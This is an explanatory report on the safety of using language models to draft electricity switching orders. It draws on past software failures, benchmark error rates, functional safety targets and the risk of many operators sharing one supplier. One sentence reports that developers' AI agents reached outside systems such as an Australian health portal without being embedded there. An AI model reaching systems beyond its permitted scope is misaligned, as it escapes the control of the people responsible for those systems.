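Developers built their capability thresholds for severe harms that new abilities make possible. Google DeepMind (2025) argues that risks should receive attention in proportion to their severity, and that its capability levels identify the threats needing the strictest governance. SiliconANGLE (2025), a trade outlet, reported that the company had refined the levels to separate these threats from "routine operational concerns". OpenAI gives a similar reason for its high bar and says its other safety work covers lesser harms. Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

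There is also a practical argument for basing thresholds on capability rather than use. A developer can test for an ability once, before release, and a safeguard such as refusing to help with a weapon then applies to every customer. The developer cannot inspect every use, because it lacks the operator's knowledge of the site. A threshold triggered by every increase in use would be crossed constantly, mostly by routine uses such as writing customer letters.

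Thresholds also address a danger that an operator's own assessment could easily miss. In 2026, developers' own agents reached outside systems in which no one had embedded them, including an Australian health portal. A hospital that had never bought a model could not have prevented this by assessing its purchases. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), addresses dangers of this kind, linking misuse and loss of control to how developers train, test and safeguard their models.

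This is a good argument for having capability thresholds, but it doesn't support a supplier's claim to a distributor that a model is safe for switching orders because it has reached none of them. Google DeepMind considers the risk of a model that has reached no threshold acceptable because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe risk scenarios, but a model needs no special ability to leave an earthing step out of a switching order.

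### Better models and wider use

Ordinary errors may become rarer as models improve, which would benefit the distributor directly if it changed nothing else. But the distributor would also have a reason to give a better model more work, more important work or less supervision.

In the control-room example, these changes could easily cancel the improvement. Suppose a new model gets 1 order in 1,000 wrong instead of 1 in 200. As before, reviewers catch 90% of wrong drafts, interlocks block 95% of the rest, and 1% of harmful events become wide blackouts, except where the table gives a different rate.

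| Model and use | Wrong drafts a year | Harmful events a year | One wide blackout every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 10,000 orders | 50 | 0.25 | 400 years |
| New model, 10,000 orders | 10 | 0.05 | 2,000 years |
| New model, 50,000 orders | 50 | 0.25 | 400 years |
| New model, 10,000 orders on lines where 5% of harmful events become blackouts | 10 | 0.05 | 400 years |
| New model, 10,000 orders, no human review | 10 | 0.5 | 200 years |

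In the last row, the model makes a fifth as many errors but causes twice as many harmful events. Reviewers caught nine in ten wrong drafts, so removing the reviewers multiplies harmful events by ten at any given error rate. The new model would have to get only 1 order in 2,000 wrong to cause no more harmful events than before.

The gain could disappear even if the reviewers stayed, because a better model's mistakes may be mostly subtle and harder to catch. If reviewers caught only half of the ten remaining wrong drafts, there would again be 0.25 harmful events a year.

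It is much less clear whether operators use up the gains in this way. CAISO's outage assistant moved from pilot to production, which is evidence of wider use but not of less human review. Without published error rates, outsiders cannot tell whether better performance outweighed the extra use.

OpenAI says that alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain broader access. By the same reasoning, a distributor that installs a better model should recalculate the risk whenever it adds orders, moves the model to more important lines or reduces review, even if the developer reports no new ability.

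## Estimating consequences from past software failures

Recalculating a risk requires an estimate of the harm an error would cause. The control-room example has so far used an assumed figure of 5 million customer-hours for a wide blackout. An assessor can find a better-grounded figure by tracing the error outward from the model to establish what the output acts on, how fast the harm spreads, who can stop it, and how long recovery takes.

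Investigations of past software failures help answer these questions because investigators can usually examine logs and interview staff. None of the four failures described here involved an AI model, so they provide direct evidence about infrastructure and the people who run it, but only indirect evidence about language models.

### What the error acts on

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It began in Ohio, where the software that warned the utility FirstEnergy's control room about tripped lines and overloads had failed. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the alarm program stalled soon after 14:14, but the operators did not report the problem to their computer staff until 15:42. Until they noticed the failure, they had no reason to see a lack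 of alarms as a sign of trouble.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. Neighbouring grid organisations phoned FirstEnergy about possible problems, but its operators did not connect these reports, and one dismissed a report of a tripped line that did not match what his own tools showed. The computer staff had received automatic messages about failing servers. They restarted one at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working. At 16:05:57 a fourth line, by then overloaded, also shut down. Within seven minutes the blackout had spread across much of the north-eastern United States and into Canada. It cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

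FirstEnergy's alarm program could not open or close breakers, so it was advisory in the sense used earlier for language models. An assessor who rates an advisory model as harmless because it cannot operate equipment would have rated the alarm program harmless too.

The blackout cannot fairly be attributed to a software bug alone. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the body that oversaw grid reliability, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions of the people and organisations involved. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) notes that the Task Force also put most of the blame on FirstEnergy, for poor communications, inadequate training and untrimmed trees. If the trees had been trimmed, the same bug might have caused only minor disruption. A consequence estimate should therefore list the other things that have to go wrong. Similarly, when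 an AI coding tool is said to have caused an outage, an assessor should find out what the tool had permission to change and who checked the change, especially if the company disputes the cause.

### How fast the harm spreads

In the 2003 blackout, each failed power line pushed its load onto others, which then failed too. Software can do damage in many places without such a chain. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the program that checked the update allowed for 21 inputs, while the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to use the missing input, it read from the wrong part of memory and crashed the computer.

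TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that CrowdStrike's faulty update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. The disruption still reached hospitals and airlines, so the number of computers is a poor guide to the harm. An assessor needs to know which computers are affected and what work stops without them. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

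Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike relied on tests it had run on this type of update in March, and that several earlier updates had caused no trouble. A trial on a few hundred computers would probably have exposed the fault, because they would have crashed when they loaded the file. Business News This Week reported that in November 2026 the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an industry group, advised companies to test changes before rolling them out more widely. A distributor can follow that advice only if it controls when it receives a new version of its model.

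### Who can stop it

Software at the US broker Knight Capital kept sending orders for 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, even though staff could see that something was wrong. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a trading function that Knight had abandoned in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched it on. Because Knight had since moved the part that counted completed trades, the old function kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.

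Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the orders continued. Senior staff saw the unwanted positions building up when the market opened. The account collecting them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders, and the positions reached about $6.65 billion.

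Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Later, the technical team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those too. Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system. It paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

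An operator who acts in time can greatly reduce the consequences of a failure. On 2 July 1996, the loss of two transmission lines in the western United States led to a blackout that affected 2 million people. Similar conditions arose the next day, but as the voltage began to collapse around Boise, an operator cut off some customers and contained the disturbance. The Task Force concluded that FirstEnergy could have averted the 2003 blackout in the same way, by cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed. The blackout affected 61,800 megawatts, about 41 times as much. Cutting demand after the fourth line failed would have been too late, but until then FirstEnergy's operators did not know they needed to act, and the company had no system to cut demand automatically.

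An assessment that names the dispatcher as the person who can stop an error should also cover how the dispatcher would find out about it, what he or she could switch off, and whether there would be time to act.

### How long recovery takes

The UK's air traffic failure of 28 August 2023 developed in about 20 seconds and took most of the day to resolve. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces it to the flight plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan was valid, but its route included both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, which share the code DVL. The software at NATS, which runs the UK's en-route air traffic control, confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. It then shut down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup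 ran the same software on the same plan, so it shut down too.

Staff could manually enter only about 60 plans an hour, compared with a typical 800 in a busy hour. Whenever engineers reconnected the system, the same plan was still at the front of the queue and shut it down again. The engineer on call took 90 minutes to reach the site. NATS waited more than four hours before asking the manufacturer for help, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

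NATS lifted the last flight restrictions at 18:03, but some passengers did not complete their journeys until the following weekend. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator publishes progress report on independent review* estimates that 300,000 people had flights cancelled, 95,000 had delays of over three hours and another 300,000 had shorter delays. The review put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. It found no safety incidents caused directly by the failure, which counts in favour of the design.

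The review panel concluded that the system should have been better at isolating a flight plan like the one that triggered the shutdown. NATS argued that the shutdown was justified because the software could not determine whether one plan or many were affected. The panel's argument is stronger, at least about the backup, since even the manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should not have let the backup receive a plan that had just shut down the main system.

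CrowdStrike's customers also recovered slowly. Many had computers running again within hours, but CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that it took until 29 July, ten days after the update, for about 99% of its Windows installations to be back online. Many of the affected computers kept restarting, so they could not easily download a repair.

For a distributor, recovery time includes the time it takes to find someone who understands the fault. At NATS, this had to be someone who knew how two systems interacted, and that person worked for the manufacturer. A distributor whose model runs inside an integrator's product should find out in advance whom it can contact about a fault on a public holiday.

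### What the failures have in common

| Failure | Fault | Speed | Recovery | Scale | Missing barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | Alarm software stalled | Nearly 1½ hours before operators reported the alarm failure; 7 minutes for the final spread | 4 days in some parts of the US | 50 million people; $4–10 billion in the US | Warning that alarms had stopped; automatic cuts in demand |
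| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code left on one of eight servers | 45 minutes | Money permanently lost | 4 million trades; $460 million | Automatic halt at a position limit |
| UK air traffic, 2023 | Two places with the same code | 20 seconds | 7 hours of flight restrictions, then days of disrupted travel | 700,000 passengers; £75–100 million | Isolation of a plan that stops the system |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 21 inputs expected, 20 supplied | Each computer crashed on loading the file | 10 days to restore about 99% | 8.5 million devices | Check on the number of inputs; trial on a few computers |

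Each failure started with something small. In three of them, the software also had wide privileges, meaning it could do a great deal without further permission. Knight's software could trade past its limits, CrowdStrike's could crash the whole computer, and NATS's could halt automatic processing for the entire country. FirstEnergy's alarm program had no such privileges, but operators depended on it so heavily that its failure did comparable damage.

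Safeguards and repairs also failed or made things worse. In 2003, relays designed to protect power lines from short circuits disconnected lines that were only overloaded, which sped up the blackout. FirstEnergy's backup server took over the stalled alarm program and failed 13 minutes later. Knight's attempted repair multiplied the bad orders. An assessor should therefore ask what each safeguard would do if it received the same bad input as the system it protects. If a language model leaves out a step, a second copy used to check its output might overlook the omission too.

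### Tracing a wrong switching order

Suppose the model names the wrong feeder and the dispatcher approves the draft. The order opens a breaker and 1,000 homes lose power. If the dispatcher notices and closes the breaker remotely after 12 minutes, the loss is 200 customer-hours. If a crew has to drive to the substation and power returns after two hours, the loss is 2,000 customer-hours, the figure assumed earlier for a local outage. Remote control of that breaker would therefore reduce the consequence by 90%, even if the model did not improve.

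Whether the outage spreads depends on the condition of the network. The Task Force describes power systems as able to withstand one or two failures, but fragile when more occur before operators have readjusted the system. Planned work takes a line out of service, so a wrong switching order is likely to come when the network has less spare capacity than usual. The distributor's engineers can simulate the error with that line already out. This would give them a better basis for estimating the size of a wide blackout than the losses from 2003, most of which occurred on other companies' networks.

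The answers are quite different if the order leaves a line live while a crew is working on it. The harm is immediate, the crew's own test of the line may be the only way to prevent it, and death is irreversible.

### Where the comparison with language models fails

Conventional software usually makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same input under the same conditions. This made the air traffic failure worse, because the backup and every restart failed on the same flight plan. It also made repair possible, and once engineers understood the fault, NATS added filters to block the combination of circumstances that triggered it. CrowdStrike likewise describes the scenario behind its own failure as "now incapable of recurring".

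If a model leaves the earthing step out of a switching order, an added instruction might prevent the omission in one case but not when an engineer words the request differently. Drafts also vary from one run to the next, so engineers may be unable to reproduce the error or confirm that they have fixed it. An estimate of recovery time should therefore include the possibility that the electricity distributor has to stop using the model for weeks and write orders by hand, which requires enough staff who still know how.

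Language model errors can also be harder to notice than a crashed computer or a trading position of several billion dollars. The air traffic software stopped because it had calculated an impossible exit before an entry, but a language model's switching order can name the wrong feeder and still be feasible, complete and well written. FirstEnergy's alarm failure is the closest parallel among the four cases, because everything looked normal for more than an hour.

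The cases probably exaggerate the danger in one respect. The control-room model drafts 10,000 orders a year, about 27 a day, and a person has to approve each one, so it could not issue orders as fast as Knight's software did during its 45-minute failure. But that limit comes from the approval step and would disappear if the distributor gave the model direct control.

### Selection bias

People remember these failures because they did so much damage. A collection of disasters can show how much harm an error can cause, but it leaves out similar errors that caused little or none. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before 14 August 2003, and one operator told investigators that such failures were not unusual. Yet when the Task Force compared the blackout with major North American disturbances since 1965, it listed the breakdown of a utility's control computers as a new feature.

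An assessor still needs to account for large failures. The Task Force also found that widespread outages, though rare, happen more often than they would under a normal distribution (a bell curve). An assessor who fitted such a curve to a record of small outages would underestimate how often large ones occur.

The air traffic case has better data on normal operation than most. The software entered service in 2018 and processed more than 15 million flight plans before this failure. One failure in about five years suggests a rate of once every five years, but with a single event the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about once a year to once in 200 years. The estimate is also biased, because nobody would have chosen this system as an example if it had not failed. A fairer estimate would include similar systems in other countries that have never had such a shutdown.

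Whether a safeguard is worth its cost depends partly on how often the failure it prevents would happen. NATS estimated that enough extra staff to enter most flight plans by hand would cost £10.75 million a year. Even if the staff prevented the entire loss from a failure costing £75 million to £100 million, they would pay for themselves only if such a failure would otherwise happen at least once every seven to nine years. The panel accepted that the expense was not justified, partly because NATS expected so much manual entry to introduce more errors.

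Near misses provide some of the missing information. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. The firm corrected the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and ten months later one of them did. A distributor can learn more cheaply by recording every wrong draft, including those the dispatcher catches, and noting how far each one got and what stopped it. After a year, the control room would have about 50 such records if its assumed error rate were correct and it caught every wrong draft.

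Those records would still leave out errors that nobody notices. A model that regularly recommends a slightly worse switching sequence might wear out equipment for years without causing an outage that anyone investigates. To find such errors, the distributor would have to check a random sample of approved orders, including ones that seemed to work.

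## Measuring error rates and comparing them with functional safety targets

The distributor can measure an error rate from a sample of checked orders, but still has to decide whether that rate is low enough. Engineers who design protective equipment answer the same question with IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. The standard sets numerical targets for how often such equipment may fail. According to Ladkin (2008), Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses it to judge whether a system has reduced risk as low as reasonably practicable, which English law requires.

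### Failures on demand and failures per hour

IEC 61508 applies to safety functions, which are actions, such as closing a valve, that bring equipment to a safe state when a hazard arises. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* distinguishes what a safety function must do from the required probability that it does so satisfactorily. IEC 61508 grades that probability in four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4, the most demanding.

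Functional safety targets use two scales, because some safety functions act rarely and others act all the time. A valve that shuts off gas after a leak may not be needed for years, so engineers ask how likely it is to fail when a leak occurs. A light curtain that stops a press whenever a worker reaches in may act hundreds of times a day, so engineers ask how many dangerous failures it has per hour. The hourly scale applies to functions needed more than once a year. PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs, which make industrial instruments, both publish the bands for these scales.

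| Level | Probability of failure on demand (one demand a year or fewer) | Dangerous failures per hour (more than one demand a year) | Upper limit of the hourly band, as one failure every |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

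A language model that dispatchers consult only after a total blackout would belong on the first scale. The control-room model belongs on the second scale because it drafts about 27 orders a day. A model that ranks alarms around the clock would also belong on the second scale.

Choosing the wrong scale makes the control-room model look far better than it is. The model gets 1 draft in 200 wrong, which falls within the SIL 2 band on the on-demand scale, so a supplier could claim SIL 2 in good faith. But 50 wrong drafts a year is about 0.0057 an hour, some 570 times the upper limit of the SIL 1 band on the hourly scale.

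That comparison counts every wrong draft as dangerous and assumes no barriers. If only a tenth of the wrong drafts were dangerous, the rate would still be 57 times the limit. With the reviewers and interlocks assumed earlier, 0.25 harmful events would occur a year, nearly three times the limit. To stay within SIL 1 without barriers, the model could make at most one dangerous error in about 114,000 drafts.

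### Error rates in grid calculations

Published tests of language models on grid problems find error rates far higher than that. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models without tools on the same 200 questions, which the researchers wrote by hand. Two of the researchers graded the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The models got 39% right overall, and the best, GPT-5.4, got 73.5%.

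The models did worst at checking whether voltages, line loadings and generators were within their limits. GPT-5.4 answered 62.5% of these questions correctly, and the ten models together only 22%. When a question could not be answered from the information given, the models recognised this in only 41% of cases. This may be the most worrying result for switching orders, because a model should request a breaker's status if it is missing.

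Better data and tools improved accuracy. On 40 questions about which parts of a network are connected, GPT-5.4 scored 70% unaided and 97.5% with verified connection data. On 40 separate problems about where to place small generators, it found the best answer in 20% of cases unaided and in 70% when it could test its proposals in a power-flow solver over five rounds. A simple rule of thumb with the same solver reached 55%, so much of the improvement probably came from the solver. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) likewise found no configuration accurate enough to replace a solver, which it defined as having an error under 1%.

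A distributor would give its model the network data, so 97.5% accuracy is a fairer figure than 70%. At that rate, the model would still answer one in 40 short questions wrong.

### Error rates in control code

Programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that run pumps, conveyors and valves. They read sensors, run a program and update their outputs many times a second. Engineers have begun to use language models to write these programs, and an error in a program can have physical effects long after it is written.

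Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight models 301 programming tasks, using four methods of generating the code. They ran each program beside a correct one and compared the outputs after every cycle. About 84% of the programs compiled into something a controller can run, but only 72% behaved correctly. In a closer study of 157 failures, checking only the final outputs would have missed 98, because the program had gone wrong and then recovered.

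*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the models' programs on a simulated plant, which catches errors such as raising a lift before the gripper has hold of the workpiece. The test ran 100 tasks under varying conditions, for a total of 473 cases, and each model wrote every program three times. GPT-5.5 completed the task in 63% of cases. It completed 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment.

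Kim and colleagues counted breaches of safety rules separately from failures to complete the task. GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 231 of the 1,393 cases that ran, or 17%. In 16 of those cases the program still completed its task, so a test of task completion alone would have passed them.

GPT-5.5 also took Chen and colleagues' test, where 84% of the programs it wrote in a single attempt were correct. Its error rate for control code is therefore 16% or 37%, depending on the benchmark. Assessors should ask a supplier who quotes either number what the tasks were.

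### Error rates in alarm handling

The best results come from alarm handling. They are also the hardest to credit to the model alone.

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested a language model's responses to upsets in a simulated chemical plant, with no human in the loop. Alhazmi works for SABIC, a chemicals company. The test ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise. Claude Sonnet 5 kept the plant within its hard limits in all 39 runs. The plant's ordinary controls alone did so in 24, so the model's help was needed in only 15 runs, from five scenarios.

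The model could only choose from a short list of actions, such as changing a setpoint, and could not operate valves directly. A conventional program checked each choice against fixed limits and, where needed, a simulation. When Alhazmi replaced the model with a simple table of rules and kept the same checks, the plant stayed within its limits just as often. The model correctly named the cause in all 15 safety-critical runs, compared with 2 of 15 for the table. That would be valuable to a plant engineer, but it is not evidence that the model made the plant safer than the rules did.

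In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) compared ways of checking a model's actions. They simulated 20 sets of equipment faults, 18 of which stopped the plant if no agent intervened. Three small models reduced this to between five and eight stops when their actions were checked before they were carried out. The smallest model tested, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops with no check, seven when fixed rules checked its actions, and 15 when a language model checked them. An assessor should not assume that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes.

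*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes 20 tests on mostly healthy signals, in which a model-based agent raised one false alarm and one redundant alarm. The paper calls the resulting 5% false alarm rate significantly better than that of existing systems, but adds that the rate would rise if the agent ran for longer on healthy data. The 5% is a rate per test, so it is little help in estimating the number of false alarms per week.

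### Average accuracy and consistency

Suppose two models each draft the same ten orders ten times, and each gets 90 of the 100 drafts right. The first model gets one order wrong all ten times, while the second gets each order wrong once. Their average accuracy is the same, but the distributor would have to handle them differently. It could have engineers write the first model's problem order by hand. It could catch many of the second model's errors by generating each draft twice and comparing the results, but this would never expose the first model's error.

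Most of the studies cannot distinguish between these models. Chowdhury and colleagues asked each model each question once. Kim and colleagues ran three rounds, in which GPT-5.5 had success rates of 63.4%, 61.1% and 63.4%. The average was steady, but these figures don't show whether the same tasks failed each time. *RestoreBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can repair grid simulations that fail to reach a solution, reports a single run of each configuration. The whole evaluation cost about $978 in model fees, and the money was spent on covering more models and scenarios rather than on repeat runs.

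*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) tested six models ten times each on a study of how a grid responds to faults. They succeeded in 90%, 90%, 70%, 100%, 100% and 0% of attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. An operator who saw it work twice in a demonstration could easily overestimate its reliability.

### Benchmark scores and field rates

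The error rate in a working control room could be higher or lower than any of these scores suggests. Chowdhury and colleagues deliberately made their questions difficult and withheld tools that an operator would provide. The mix of tasks in the tests also differs from that in real work. If a factory had nine easy programming jobs for every hard one, GPT-5.5's results in Kim and colleagues' test would imply a success rate of 78% instead of 63%.

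Benchmark questions are usually complete and clearly worded, while a real work request may use a local abbreviation or an out-of-date diagram. Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated plant with measurements from physical equipment. Many of Chen and colleagues' tasks came from public code, which the models may have seen in training. None of these studies includes a switching order.

The distributor can measure its own error rate by having the model draft orders for a trial period while engineers keep writing the real ones, then comparing its drafts with theirs. If 5 of 1,000 drafts were wrong, the best estimate would be 1 in 200. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 86, or between 16 and 116 wrong drafts a year. Even after 1,000 careful checks, the figure of 50 wrong drafts a year used in the control-room example would be uncertain by a factor of two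 or three.

### How much testing a low error rate requires

It takes far more testing to show that errors are very rare. Let p be the error rate that the distributor wants to rule out, and n the number of drafts it tests. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors at all would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The distributor can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p once that chance has fallen to 5%:

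(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 / p

Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 error-free drafts, and showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If one error turns up, showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 drafts instead of 3,000.

The control room produces 3,000 drafts in less than four months, but would need 30 years to produce 300,000. Checking all 300,000 at ten minutes each would take an engineer 50,000 hours. The distributor could generate test requests artificially, but the trials have to be independent and resemble real work. Rewording 500 old requests 600 times each would produce 300,000 drafts, but much less evidence than 300,000 independent requests would provide.

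The same arithmetic shows that the published results can establish little about rare errors. The bounds below assume independent trials, which favors the studies.

| Result | Errors seen | The true rate could be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with verified network data (Chowdhury and colleagues) | 1 in 40 | 1 in 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 on upsets that ordinary controls could not handle (Alhazmi) | 0 in 15 | 1 in 6 |
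| Either of the two best models in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* | 0 in 10 | 1 in 4 |
| A perfect score on all 301 of Chen and colleagues' tasks (hypothetical) | 0 in 301 | 1 in 100 |

Without barriers, the control-room model would need to make dangerous errors in fewer than 1 in 114,000 drafts to stay within SIL 1. Demonstrating that rate would take about 342,000 drafts without a dangerous error, or 34 years of normal work.

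No model will stay in service that long. If the developer replaced it every six months, each version would produce about 5,000 drafts. Even six months without an error would only support a claim of fewer than 1 error in about 1,700 drafts, and the count would start again with the next version.

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot feasibly demonstrate extremely low failure rates in conventional software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered the rates that aircraft control requires. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of failure-free testing, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Comparing the answers of several independently written programs does not avoid the problem, because the calculation then depends on the programs failing independently,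 and checking that assumption would take about as much testing as demonstrating the failure rate directly.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini showed that if software has run for a certain time without failing, and we had no strong prior reason to trust it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about even. They also considered other evidence, such as sound development methods and experience with similar systems, and concluded that it was not enough to establish ultrahigh dependability.

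Neither paper says that testing is useless. A distributor willing to run enough tests can verify an error rate of 1 in 1,000. But both papers assume that the program stays the same during testing, and a distributor that buys access to an online model often cannot assume that.

### Whether a SIL can apply to a language model

A safety engineer could object to comparing a model's error rate with a functional safety target, because IEC 61508 does not require a failure rate for software. Hardware wears out at unpredictable moments, so engineers can estimate how often a relay will fail. A software fault is present from the day someone writes it and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. IEC 61508 calls such faults systematic and deals with them mainly by prescribing how to specify, write and check the software. The workshop slides *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024)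 accordingly start by quantifying random hardware failures. ABB's *SIL Methodology* describes the evidence for a SIL as "far more than a quantitative exercise".

The engineer could add that SILs apply only to safety functions. A tool that drafts orders for a dispatcher to approve is not a safety function, so the SIL 1 target does not apply to it.

Both points about the standard are correct. It would be wrong to say that the control-room model "fails SIL 1", and an error rate a thousand times lower would not be enough to certify a model. But the comparison can still show that a model is too unreliable for safety work. If a model makes errors hundreds of times more often than the least demanding safety function is allowed to fail dangerously, the distributor cannot rely on it to keep a crew safe. This supports the warning from CISA and its partners against letting language models make safety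 decisions.

Error rates are meaningful even for systematic failures. The underlying fault may always be present, but the requests that trigger it arrive unpredictably, so the failures have a measurable frequency. Littlewood and Strigini's argument relies on this. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), a Norwegian guide to the reliability of safety systems, includes "test independent failures" among its measures of lost safety. Randomness in a language model's output adds to the unpredictability.

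The claim that an advisory tool falls outside the standard is the weaker part of the objection, because the tool can change what the real safety functions have to achieve. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula for functions that act rarely:

PFD = h / d

The highest acceptable probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the accident rate the company will tolerate (h) divided by how often the safety function has to act (d). Suppose a distributor will tolerate one accident in 500 years. When engineers write the orders, a dangerous one reaches the interlocks once in ten years, so the interlocks must fail no more than 1 time in 50, which is in the SIL 1 band. If a drafting model raises the rate of dangerous orders to one a year, the interlocks must fail no more than 1 time in 500, which is in the SIL 2 band. Interlocks built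 only to the first target would then be inadequate, even though the model itself has no SIL.

In the control-room example, five wrong drafts a year get past the reviewers. If all five are dangerous, the interlocks have to act more than once a year, so the on-demand scale no longer applies to them, even though their assumed failure rate of 1 in 20 would correspond to SIL 1 on that scale.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

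BSI, the British standards body, has published a proposal for new work which says that existing international functional safety standards, such as IEC 61508, do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems.

The main document so far is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, January 2024), which BSI still listed as current in its catalogue in August 2026. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The control-room example is closest to the second case, since conventional interlocks stand between the model's drafts and the breakers. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods without setting requirements.

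TR 5469 contains advice but no requirements, so a supplier can tell a distributor that it has followed the advice, but it cannot show that its product complies with TR 5469. Requirements are due in its successor, TS 22440, which has three parts. ISO/IEC registered part 1, on requirements, as a project in May 2024, and DIN, the German standards body, still described it as a project in May 2026 in its entry *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 will give guidance and part 3 will give examples. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of part 3 on 11 April 2026, but a committee draft can still change considerably before publication.

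## When many operators depend on the same few models

Error rates and safety targets describe one operator's system and do not show whether other operators will have problems at the same time. This matters because neighbouring utilities often help one another through a failure. A common-mode failure is one in which several components or organisations fail together from a shared cause.

Operators that rely on language models can fail together if their shared supplier has an outage or releases a faulty update, or if models from different suppliers make the same mistake. An outage is obvious because drafts stop arriving. A faulty update is harder to notice because drafts keep arriving and may look normal. A mistake that several models share is the hardest to notice, because an engineer who compares the models' drafts will find that they agree.

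### The same average with a worse tail

Suppose 20 distributors each have a 1% chance of losing their model on any given day. On average, 0.2 of them will lose it each day (20 × 0.01) whether they use 20 unrelated suppliers or share one, but the spread around that average is very different in the two cases.

| Distributors without a model that day | 20 unrelated suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
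| None | 81.8% | 99% |
| 1 | 16.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0 |
| 3 to 19 | 0.1% | 0 |
| All 20 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1% |

Suppose also that the distributors can lend each other enough engineers to run three control rooms by hand. With unrelated suppliers, four or more distributors would lose their models on the same day about once in 64 years. With one shared supplier, all 20 would lose theirs at once three or four times a year, and most would get no help.

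No distributor could discover this from its own records, because they would show the model missing on 1 day in 100 in both cases. To discover it, someone has to know which suppliers the other distributors use.

There is some evidence that an outage at one supplier already affects many users at once. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. The finding concerns investors, and the report cites no similar study of control rooms.

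### Faulty updates

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation report, warns that suppliers may change the model behind a service without adequate notice, and that going back to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible. The Board published the final version on 15 October, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

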